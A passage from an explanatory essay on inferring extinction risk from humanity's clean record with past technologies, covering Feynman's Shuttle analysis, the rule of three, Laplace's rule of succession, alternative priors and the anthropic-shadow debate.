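On the day before Challenger's last launch, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the risk of losing a shuttle at 12 percent per flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of this risk ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

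It would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one launch a day for more than 800 years, to bring the upper bound down to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote that if the risk really were that low, tests would produce only a string of perfect flights, and all anyone could conclude was that the risk was probably less than 1 in the number of flights so far. For 24 flights, that is about 4 percent. His version is less strict than the rule of three and corresponds to a confidence level of about 64 percent.

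Feynman also criticized the way NASA used its record. Officials often accepted a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next. If a player spins the cylinder of a six-chamber revolver before every shot, it takes 17 shots without a death before a 95 percent bound excludes there being a bullet in it. At the same confidence level, the Shuttle's record was long enough to exclude a risk of 1 in 6 per flight, but not 1 in 10.

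The first of two checks on these figures is the Shuttle's full history. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the last flight, number 135, landed in July 2011. Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 2* lists two vehicles, Challenger and Columbia, and 14 astronauts lost over the program's 30 years. Two losses in 135 flights is about 1.5 percent, or 1 in 68, which is close to what the engineers had said.

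But that average combines early flights with later ones that NASA had made safer. The second check is a study that NASA carried out near the end of the program to find out how dangerous each stage had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the agency's detailed model of everything that could destroy a shuttle to earlier stages of the program. Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of training slides from the same NASA center, explains that the analysts began with the Shuttle as it was at the end and removed the safety improvements one by one.

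The results were much worse than even the engineers had feared. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a Florida Today newspaper report that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. The published paper seems to have revised the first figure, since Orr cites it for a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces that figure. By one of the last flights, in 2011, the risk had fallen to about 1 in 90.

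If these estimates are right, the upper bound of 11.7 percent held, but not by much. The engineers' figure was about ten times too low and the managers' about 10,000 times too low. The next table shows what each figure implied about the flights up to Challenger:

| Source of the figure | Risk per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance that the first loss comes on flight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
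| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 79% | 0.8% |
| Final record | 1 in 68 | 70% | 1.0% |
| NASA's later study, early flights | about 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.8% |

Before Challenger, the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure to the engineers', though they differed by a factor of a thousand. The accident decided between them, because it was nearly 800 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. But it did not help decide between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, because a first loss on flight 25 was almost equally likely at either rate. A rate of 1 in 100 made a loss on any given flight unlikely, while a rate of 1 in 10 made the 24 earlier flights without a loss unlikely.

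The later study's figures also warrant some caution, because they come from a model built by people who knew about both accidents. With a risk of 1 in 10, NASA had only about an 8 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so either it was lucky or the estimate is somewhat high. The estimate is still plausible, because at that risk there was about a 27 percent chance of losing no more than one shuttle in the first 25 flights.

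The Shuttle program manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today that NASA now understood what the real risk had been, but that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for the estimate of 1 in 10, which depended on decades of later experience. But the upper bound needed only a count of flights and simple arithmetic, so anyone at NASA in 1986 could have seen that 24 successes were consistent with a risk of 1 in 10.

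A bound based on counting doesn't depend on anyone understanding the causes of failure, so unlike a detailed analysis, it includes dangers nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what NASA's model would have shown before the shuttle's 25th flight without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. They concluded that the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time, which implies a prediction of roughly 1 in 50. The analysts would have underrated the booster seals and the falling insulation that later destroyed Columbia, because no one yet appreciated how dangerous they were. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, found that studies from a dozen years after the first launch were still far too optimistic, and they attribute much of this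 to the neglect of human error.

A tally has the weakness of leaving out warnings. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists gas leaks or similar trouble at the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. The rule of three counts all 14 as successes. On one flight, hot gas eroded a seal a third of the way through, and officials treated the remaining two-thirds as a comfortable margin. Feynman replied that if a bridge cracks under its normal load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam.

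Feynman expected a machine with a substantial risk of failure to show troubles and near failures along the way. None of the listed general-purpose technologies has come close to killing everyone, which by his reasoning suggests a risk well below 12 percent. The absence of near misses is stronger evidence if an extinction would usually follow a series of smaller disasters, as the loss of Challenger followed a series of damaged seals, but it would be weak evidence about a danger that gives no warning.

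The Shuttle also gives reason to doubt that survival itself makes people safer. Hamlin found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA was not dealing with the main sources of danger. The risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents revealed those sources. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. In between, the risk rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam insulation and more debris began to strike the shuttle. A clean record of earlier flights could not have revealed that change. NASA could study the wreckage of Challenger and try again, but nobody would be left to make improvements after an extinction.

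The Shuttle shows that a run of 24 successes can end on the next attempt, but one case can't show how often this happens. People remember the Shuttle's record because it ended in disaster, and they have forgotten countless machines that worked 24 times and kept working. To find out how well a run of successes usually predicts the next attempt, someone would have to choose cases without knowing how they ended.

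NASA had a much more informative record than the Shuttle's own 24 flights. Its range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public during launches, had reviewed the history of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Every Shuttle flight used two such rockets. Because the sample included failures, it could show that the managers' figure was too low, which no number of successful Shuttle flights could have done. There is no such sample for human extinction, so the clean record can only give an upper bound on the risk.

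## Estimating the risk of the next technology with the rule of succession

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, but betting on the next technology requires a single probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for this in the 1770s, called the rule of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, its probability on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). For 24 technologies, none of which caused extinction, that is 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent.

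Most of the criticism of the rule concerns the prior that it starts from.

### Deriving the rule

Laplace started from complete ignorance about *p*, the per-technology risk. He treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 81 and 82 percent as between 1 and 2 percent. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The rule then follows from a game with random numbers:

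1. Pick a number at random between 0 and 1, and let it be *p*.
2. Pick another number in the same way for each technology. The technology causes extinction if its number is lower than *p*, which happens with probability *p*.
3. None of the 24 technologies caused extinction, so all 24 numbers were higher than *p*. That makes *p* the lowest of the 25 numbers picked so far.
4. Pick a 26th number for the next technology. It causes extinction only if this number is lower than *p*, and so the lowest of all 26. Any of the 26 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, and the order of the first 25 tells us nothing about where the new one will fall, so the chance is 1 in 26.

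Averaging over *p* gives the same result. For a given *p*, the probability that *n* technologies cause no extinction is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages to 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. Someone with a uniform prior would therefore have given 24 technologies a 1 in 25 chance of causing no extinction, and 25 technologies a 1 in 26 chance. Dividing 1/26 by 1/25 gives a 25/26 probability that the 25th technology causes no extinction if the first 24 didn't, so the risk that it does is 1/26.

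### The estimate and the upper bound in one distribution

Laplace's method gives a probability distribution over every value of *p*, as well as an average. It starts by giving each value the same weight, then multiplies that weight by (1 − *p*)²⁴, the probability of the clean record if *p* had that value. A risk of 1 percent keeps 79 percent of its weight, while a risk of 10 percent keeps only 8 percent. Scaling the weights to add to 1 gives the curve 25(1 − *p*)²⁴, a Beta(1, 25) distribution.

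The curve is highest at zero and falls steadily. Half of the probability lies below 2.7 percent, and 95 percent of it lies below 11.3 percent. The average is 3.8 percent, which is higher than the median because the curve has a long tail of larger values. A bettor should use the average, because the chance that the next technology causes extinction is the average of *p* over all its possible values, weighted by their probability.

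The figures of about 4 and 12 percent are therefore the mean and the 95 percent upper bound of the same distribution. The distribution's exact upper bound is slightly lower than the 11.7 percent from the exact frequentist calculation because the uniform prior lowers the bound as much as one more harmless technology would. Winkler and colleagues give a Bayesian rule of three, 3/(*n* + 1), which includes this extra technology in the denominator. For 24 technologies, this gives exactly 12 percent.

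The two bounds are nearly equal, but they mean different things. Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to unknown quantities such as *p*, so someone who accepts the uniform prior can say there is a 95 percent chance that *p* is below 11.3 percent. Anyone who makes this claim has to defend the prior.

### What the uniform prior assumes

The average of the values from 0 to 1 is one half, so before there was any record, someone with a uniform prior would have given the first technology on the list, the domestication of plants, a 50 percent chance of ending humanity. That person would have given humanity only a 4 percent chance of surviving all 24 technologies.

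Few people, if any, would defend those numbers, yet the estimate of 3.8 percent depends on them. The record contains no extinctions, so it alone would suggest a risk of zero. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding two imaginary technologies to the record, one that caused extinction and one that did not. Together with the 24 real technologies, they give one extinction in 26 cases, or 3.8 percent.

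Davidson ran into the same problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, while estimating when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence. He first tried Laplace's rule, with each year since 1956 as a trial. The rule implied that in 1956 the field had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in its first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson considers this implausibly high starting probability the rule's main problem, because some of the excess remains after decades of failure. The same excess makes the rule overestimate extinction risk if the true starting risk was far below one half.

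How much this matters depends on where a more reasonable person would start. If the prior keeps the weight of one imaginary extinction, the clean record lowers a starting risk of 1 in *N* to 1 in *N* + 24. A risk of 1 in 2 falls to 1 in 26, but 1 in 100 falls only to 1 in 124, or about 0.8 percent. The record should therefore greatly reassure someone who thought new technologies extremely dangerous, but barely change the estimate of someone who started at 1 percent.

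Laplace knew that his rule left out knowledge of causes. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), a history of the rule, describes its most notorious use, in which Laplace calculated the odds that the sun would rise the next day. He assumed that it had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 times, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers ridiculed him for this, usually without quoting his next sentence, in which he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise.

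Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on this kind of reasoning, had already given a similar warning that such calculations "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". He imagined a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will return. The equivalent for technologies would be someone who knows that people adopted 24 things and survived, but does not know what a wheel or a printing press is.

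The 19th-century English logician Augustus De Morgan called the rule's probabilities that the next case will be like the earlier ones "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise. A minimum probability that the next technology will be harmless implies a maximum risk, so on his reading 3.8 percent is too high for anyone who knows why wheels and printing presses are harmless. But 3.8 percent is a maximum only if the other knowledge is reassuring. Someone with a specific reason to think that the next technology is more dangerous than the previous 24 could reasonably put the risk higher.

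Critics also attacked the idea that ignorance justifies equal probabilities. John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a 50 percent chance of being true. Zabell calls this appeal to ignorance the rule's Achilles' heel, and concludes that alternatives are equally probable only when people judge them to be so. The estimate can also change with how the possibilities are divided. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, each starts with a probability of one half. If survival is split into surviving a global disaster and surviving without one, each of the three outcomes starts at one third. After 24 technologies without an extinction, however, the estimated risk from the next one is 1 in 26 with two outcomes and 1 in 27 with three, so this particular ambiguity has little effect.

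### The Jeffreys prior

Statisticians who want a prior that adds little information often use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), instead of the uniform prior. It puts more weight on values of *p* close to 0 and close to 1, which suits someone who thinks that most kinds of event either almost always happen or almost never do. It is equivalent to adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary harmless case to the record, so real cases outweigh it sooner than they outweigh the uniform prior.

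After 24 clean cases the total is 25 cases with half an extinction, which gives an estimate of 2 percent. The table compares the two priors:

| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the first technology, before any record | 50% | 50% |
| Chance, before any record, that all 24 are harmless | 4% | 11% |
| Estimate for the next technology | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Value that *p* is equally likely to be above or below | 2.7% | 0.9% |
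| 95 percent upper bound | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| Probability that *p* is above 1 percent | 78% | 49% |
| Probability that *p* is above 10 percent | 7% | 2% |

Both priors start at 50 percent, so switching from one to the other does not remove that objection. It does halve the estimate, even though the record is the same and both priors are supposed to express ignorance.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors would give almost the same answer if the record were long and included several extinctions. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, notes that standard priors distort estimates most when few events have been observed, and this record has none. The Jeffreys prior already puts a lot of weight very close to zero, and a record without events shifts still more weight there. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its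 Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among those meant to express ignorance, which is a reason to report its estimate of 4 percent as the standard figure, as long as the Jeffreys estimate of 2 percent appears next to it.

### Why a cautious prior can mislead

People also defend the uniform prior as cautious, since it gives higher risk estimates than the usual alternatives. Winkler and colleagues argue that such caution can backfire. In the case of James Smith's newborn daughter, a cautiously high estimate of the test's false-alarm rate made it seem less likely that she was ill.

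A cautious prior could lead to a worse choice, as the example of a new contrast agent shows. The new agent caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients, while the old agent causes them in 0.15 percent of patients. With a uniform prior, the estimated risk for the new agent is 1 in 169, or about 0.6 percent. That is about four times the old agent's risk, so a doctor who relied on this estimate would keep using the old agent.

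Winkler and colleagues then tried a prior closer to what a doctor might expect. Its average was the old agent's risk, and it gave a 95 percent chance that the new agent was less than five times as dangerous as the old. With this prior, the new agent's estimated risk after the 167 patients is 0.022 percent, about a seventh of the old agent's. If those expectations were reasonable, a doctor who chose the old agent out of caution would be giving patients the more dangerous drug.

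Laplace's rule assigns the same 3.8 percent risk of extinction to any new general-purpose technology, including one that could protect people from pandemics or asteroids. A government that treated this figure as a prudent estimate might reject a technology that would have lowered the total risk of extinction.

Winkler and colleagues recommend being candid instead of conservative, which means putting everything known about the problem into the prior, reporting the whole distribution, and leaving any extra caution to the decision. This is harder for extinction than for contrast agents, because there is no older technology with a known extinction risk to start from. The advice still rules out choosing a prior because the resulting estimate seems suitably alarming or reassuring.

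### The risk from several future technologies

AI will probably not be the last general-purpose technology. If people keep adopting new ones, the chance that at least one causes extinction is higher than the chance that the next one does.

Each new technology that proves harmless lengthens the record and lowers the estimate for the next one, so multiplying 3.8 percent by the number of technologies would overstate their combined risk. The chance that the next technology is harmless is 25/26. If it is, the chance for the one after that is 26/27, and so on. For the next five technologies, the product of these fractions simplifies to 25/30, which leaves a risk of 5/30, or 17 percent. In general, the chance that at least one of the next *m* technologies causes extinction is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

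| Further technologies (*m*) | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 17% | 9% |
| 10 | 29% | 16% |
| 25 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 | 80% | 56% |

If new general-purpose technologies keep arriving at the 20th century's rate, the next five will take about 70 years to appear and the next ten about 140. The percentages include the risk of extinction from those technologies at any time, even after those periods.

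The formula also covers a finite urn whose balls are not put back after they are drawn. Bostrom's urn is of this kind, and nobody knows how many balls are left in it. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad assumed that every possible mixture of colors was equally likely and got the same answer for the next ball as Laplace, however many balls the urn had held. Zabell recounts that two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found this in 1799. A forecaster can therefore estimate the risk of the next general-purpose technology without knowing how many remain to be invented. The total does affect the chance that none is ever lethal. If there will only ever be 100 general-purpose technologies, that chance is 25/101, or about 25 percent.

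Many people find the bottom rows of the table strange. After 24 harmless technologies, the rule gives only an even chance that the next 25 will all be harmless too, and as *m* increases the risk approaches 100 percent. De Morgan gave a similar example in which 100 cases have all turned out the same way and 1,000 remain. The odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest following the pattern. He admitted that this is "at variance with all our notions". Jeffreys later wrote that so little confidence did not match his own state of belief "or anybody else's".

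This happens because a uniform prior gives no weight to *p* being exactly zero. If every technology carries some risk, however small, an endless series will eventually include a lethal one. The Jeffreys prior has the same property, though its percentages rise more slowly.

### Freitas-Groff's count of threatening inventions

One objection to using the 24 technologies is that many of them were never going to cause extinction. Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by going through a timeline of historic inventions and counting only those for which he could construct a story of how they might lead to a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. He then applied the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 1/(2*n* + 2) that the next such invention causes extinction after *n* have not.

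He did the calculation with three different counts. One included each threatening invention separately. Another put them into distinct categories, because some inventions simply made earlier ones obsolete. For the third he looked at today's emerging technologies, worked out what share of them people plausibly consider an extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. The counts in the table follow from the percentages he published for a fifty-year horizon, and the last row applies his method to the general-purpose technologies:

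| What is counted | *n* | Estimate for the next case | Risk at which the clean record had a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Threatening inventions, estimated from today's share | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 2.0% | 17% |

His counts for a ten-year horizon are slightly higher, at about 92 inventions and 10 categories, presumably because more inventions have been around for ten years than for fifty.

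The estimates differ by a factor of ten, though they all use the same history and the same prior. The categories are probably a better unit than the individual inventions, since testing a series of more and more powerful explosives is closer to repeating one test than to running separate ones. But no rule determines where one category ends and the next begins, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that deciding what would have seemed threatening is subjective.

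He also warns that the results depend heavily on the prior, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction. A uniform prior would nearly double his estimates, to between about 1.2 and 11 percent. He expects even the original figures to be too high, partly because his calculation "starts from a 50/50 prior".

His calculation does support the conclusion that the estimated risk from general-purpose technologies stays close to 2 to 4 percent when we consider only inventions that people had some reason to fear, unless we count every invention separately. That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any clean record of 7 to 25 cases gives an estimate of a few percent.

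### Laplace's rule and Bostrom's urn

Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the formula for several draws to Bostrom's urn. (The forum is a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good.) He wanted the risk of extinction over the next century and had to decide what counts as drawing a ball. He tried four answers:

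| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year in the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

Harling's results show that the kind of unit matters a great deal, although he thought the choice of unit made little difference and said he had not proved it. When the numbers are large, *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones. If a draw is a year since farming began, the next century will add 1 percent to the draws so far, but if it is a billion dollars of output, the next century will bring nearly ten times as many draws as there have been since 1750. Harling was right about the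 size of the unit, since counting output in millions of dollars instead of billions would leave the ratio unchanged and still give 90 percent.

He advised readers not to take the model too literally. He concluded that if the future will bring much more technological progress than the past, the lack of harm so far is not enough to make anyone confident that future technologies are safe.

The 90 percent figure is hard to believe, because most economic output consists of things people already know how to make. Producing another billion dollars' worth of bread, for example, does not introduce a new technology. But his conclusion does not depend on that figure. If the next century brings seven general-purpose technologies, as the 20th did, Laplace's rule gives a 22 percent chance that at least one of them eventually causes extinction.

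Nuño Sempere objected to Harling that people can make this calculation only if they have survived, so they will underestimate the risk if it was high. Harling answered that Bostrom's black balls need not cause extinction, so there could be survivors to record them. That is a fair point about Bostrom's urn, but it does not answer Sempere's objection when the event being counted is extinction.

Sempere also thought that Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high, because it always predicts that an event will happen given enough opportunities. He would allow some chance that the urn contains no black balls, which would eventually bring his estimate close to zero.

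J. B. S. Haldane, a British scientist, had worked out how to allow for this in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, explain his method and correct a slip in his formula. In its simplest version, it gives a 50 percent chance that the event can never happen and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over all possible values of *p*. Applied to general-purpose technologies, it works like this:

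1. If *p* is zero, a clean record is certain. If *p* could be anything, the chance of 24 clean cases is 1 in 25.
2. The record is therefore 25 times more probable if *p* is zero. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds that *p* is zero, which rise from even to 25 to 1. That is a probability of 96 percent.
3. There remains a 1 in 26 chance that *p* is not zero. In that case Laplace's rule applies, and the risk from the next technology is 1 in 26.
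4. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 676, or about 0.15 percent.

The combined risk from several technologies also falls sharply, to about 0.6 percent for the next five and 1.1 percent for the next ten. It never exceeds 3.8 percent, however many follow. On these assumptions, Sempere was right that the rule's figures are far too high.

However, the drop comes mostly from comparing zero risk with a very weak alternative, the uniform prior. Someone who held that prior would have expected an extinction long ago, so the record counts heavily against it. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version in which the alternative can start from a lower risk. If it starts at 1 percent instead of 50, the likelihood ratio falls from 25 to about 1.2, and the chance that *p* is zero rises only from 50 to 55 percent.

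It is also unclear why zero risk should start with a 50 percent chance. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the method with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture could hold without exception, and mathematicians have checked it for about 2 quintillion even numbers. No comparable law rules out a widely used technology killing everyone.

Sempere said he would rather work out how extinction could happen and how likely each path is. For existing technologies, he suggested looking at close calls, such as those with nuclear weapons. Close calls have actually happened, so an analyst who counts them has some data and depends less on the prior.

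## Whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence

Sempere's objection to the urn calculation also applies to the rule of three and the rule of succession. If any of the 24 technologies had caused extinction, nobody would be alive to compile the list. Anyone who counts general-purpose technologies will therefore find that none caused extinction, whether the risk was one in a million or one in two. A blog post called *we live in the luckiest timeline* concludes from this that people can draw "basically zero insight" about extinction risks from having survived them.

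Everyone accepts that only survivors can inspect the record, a fact known as observer selection, but they disagree about whether it makes the record worthless as evidence.

### Two thousand worlds

In 1,000 hypothetical worlds like ours, every general-purpose technology carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. In another 1,000, the risk is 10 percent. After 24 technologies, about 786 of the low-risk worlds and 80 of the high-risk worlds survive. People in all 866 see the same record of 24 technologies without extinction, so they can't tell from it which kind of world they live in.

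One way to reason is to take one's own survival as given. A living person was bound to find a clean record, so the probability of the record is 1 for every value of *p*, the per-technology risk. Because the record is equally probable under every value of *p*, it cannot favor or rule out any of them. The upper bound therefore rises from 12 to 100 percent, and the estimate from Laplace's rule stays at its starting figure of 50 percent. A survivor in one of the 866 worlds would still think the two kinds of world equally likely, and would put the risk from the next technology at 5.5 percent, the average of 1 and 10 percent.

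The other way is to count survival as evidence. High-risk worlds rarely last this long, so a survivor has a 91 percent chance of living in a low-risk one (786 out of 866). The average risk across the surviving worlds is 1.8 percent.

Suppose the survivors now bet on whether the 25th technology will destroy their world. It will destroy about 8 of the 786 low-risk worlds and 8 of the 80 high-risk ones, or 16 out of 866 (1.8 percent). This matches the estimate of the people who counted their survival as evidence. Those who did not count it overestimate the risk by a factor of three.

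This works because the example began with equal numbers of both kinds of world. Survival multiplies the odds of living in a low-risk world by about ten, but it doesn't determine the starting odds. With 100 high-risk worlds for every low-risk one, most survivors would live in high-risk worlds. The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, illustrates this with someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and declares it safe. A friend might answer that a dead juggler could not have said so. Dynomight suggests the friend really means that juggling chainsaws was very likely to be dangerous from the start, and that a few months without an accident are too little evidence to outweigh that.

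### The anthropic shadow

The best-known argument for distrusting a survivor's record is in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The title refers to the part of history that nobody could observe, because its disasters would have left no observers. The paper mainly concerns natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from craters and ash.

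In one simple model, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and survive, and 500 have an eruption, of which 50 survive. Only 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high.

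The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. If a type of eruption always kills everyone, survivors will never find one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. Extinction by technology is by definition such an event, so their conclusion, if correct, would also undermine estimates based on the clean record of general-purpose technologies.

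The figure of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows the risk and wants to predict what survivors will find. A forecaster instead has to infer the risk from what survivors find. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias disappears in this case. He agrees that survivors find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out, so survivors with a long enough record can trust the frequency they observe.

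We can check this with the same volcano. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods and found one eruption. Their record suggests a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption per period, and multiplying by 5.5 as a correction would make it 1 in 2. Out of a million worlds where the chance is 1 in 2, about 540 survive 11 periods with exactly one eruption. Out of a million where it is 1 in 11, about 38,600 do. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 70 to 1 in favor of the uncorrected rate.

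Thomas thinks the shadow seems plausible because of a misleading comparison. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, a catch of only large fish provides no evidence about small ones. But suppose the fisher knows that the net was designed to catch every fish in that pond. Then the big holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. The fisher could not have caught a small fish in either case, so what the evidence shows also depends on whether the size of the holes is connected to the size of the fish. Human survival is connected to extinction risk, since a high risk makes survival less likely.

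Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched Earth. Her existence doesn't depend on Earth's survival, so she can count the years without a fatal eruption as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either could learn anything about volcanoes from that. Likewise, a Martian economist who had watched humanity adopt 24 technologies could use the rules of three and succession, and if Thomas is right, an economist on Earth can too.

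Toby Crisford reached the same conclusion earlier in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and added an example with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Someone who takes survival as given has learned nothing about which gun it was, and should be willing to switch guns for a second round. A player who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while one who keeps the first gun has about a 50 percent chance.

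Jonas Moss, a commenter, had defended taking survival as given because nobody can observe their own nonexistence. The example of the two guns changed his mind, because his approach ignored the possibility of death when learning about the gun but considered it when deciding whether to fire again. He was still uncomfortable pretending that people could have observed their own nonexistence. His discomfort is understandable, but counting survival as evidence only requires that people might not have survived, and someone could have said so in advance.

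### Assumptions that bring the shadow back

Philosophers have proposed general rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if someone had picked them at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favor hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions to the Cold War. In her example, the risk that a cold war would end in extinction is equally likely to be 99 percent or 10 percent. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Before people learn which period they live in, self-indication favors the lower risk because the expected population is larger under it, while self-sampling gives even odds. Once people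 learn that they live after the cold war, both assumptions favor the lower risk by 90 to 1, the ratio of the two survival chances, 90 percent and 1 percent. Taylor had expected self-sampling to support the anthropic shadow but found that it didn't.

The two assumptions agree here because her example has only one inhabited world, and every history in which people survive has the same total population. With many worlds they can disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds and the risk is the same in all of them, perhaps because the laws of physics determine which technologies are lethal. Either every world has a 1 percent risk per technology or every world has a 10 percent risk, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Some worlds will probably survive in either case, so the mere existence of survivors shows very little. Under self-sampling, the answer now depends on which observers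 belong to the group that people imagine themselves drawn from. (Philosophers call this group a reference class too, but it contains observers rather than past cases.)

The table gives the odds after 24 technologies, assuming that the same number of people live in each interval between one technology and the next:

| How people treat their own existence | Odds that the risk is 1 percent and not 10 percent |
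|---|---|
| They take it as given | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | about 10 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from people alive just after the 24th technology | 1 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who has lived so far | about 4 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who will ever live, if technologies keep coming | about 1 to 1 |

In the third row the shadow returns in full, because everyone in the group has a clean record whatever the risk. The last row gives almost the same odds for a different reason. If the risk is 1 percent, about ten times as many people will live in total, most of them long after the 24th technology, so it would be surprising to be alive this early. This is the doomsday argument, which treats an early place in human history as evidence that history will be short. It is a coincidence that this argument almost exactly offsets the evidence from survival. After 50 technologies, the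 evidence from survival would be much stronger.

Crisford therefore thinks that the anthropic shadow can be defended only by assuming many inhabited worlds and a very narrow group of observers. He objects that, outside a toy example, nobody can say where to draw the group's boundary. The group might contain observers 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, or observers 100,000 years after they acquired language. He applies a test from Bostrom, who helped originate the idea of the shadow and wrote elsewhere that conclusions of this kind are respectable only if they hold under different choices of group. The shadow fails that test, though the doomsday argument does too.

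The newest work also counts against the narrow group. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose that people use all their evidence, including the fact that they exist, and treat their existence as something that could have been otherwise. They argue that any group large enough for the question leads to the same substantive conclusions. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes the related point that selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why a world with life exists.

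Others still defend the objection for the many-worlds case. The philosopher Ember Reed argues that if many worlds exist, the absence of a global nuclear catastrophe in this one does not show that the risk was low. The argument depends heavily on the long list of nuclear close calls, which Reed thinks ordinary explanations fail to account for. Those close calls would be worrying even if there were only one world.

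### Evidence that extinction would not have erased

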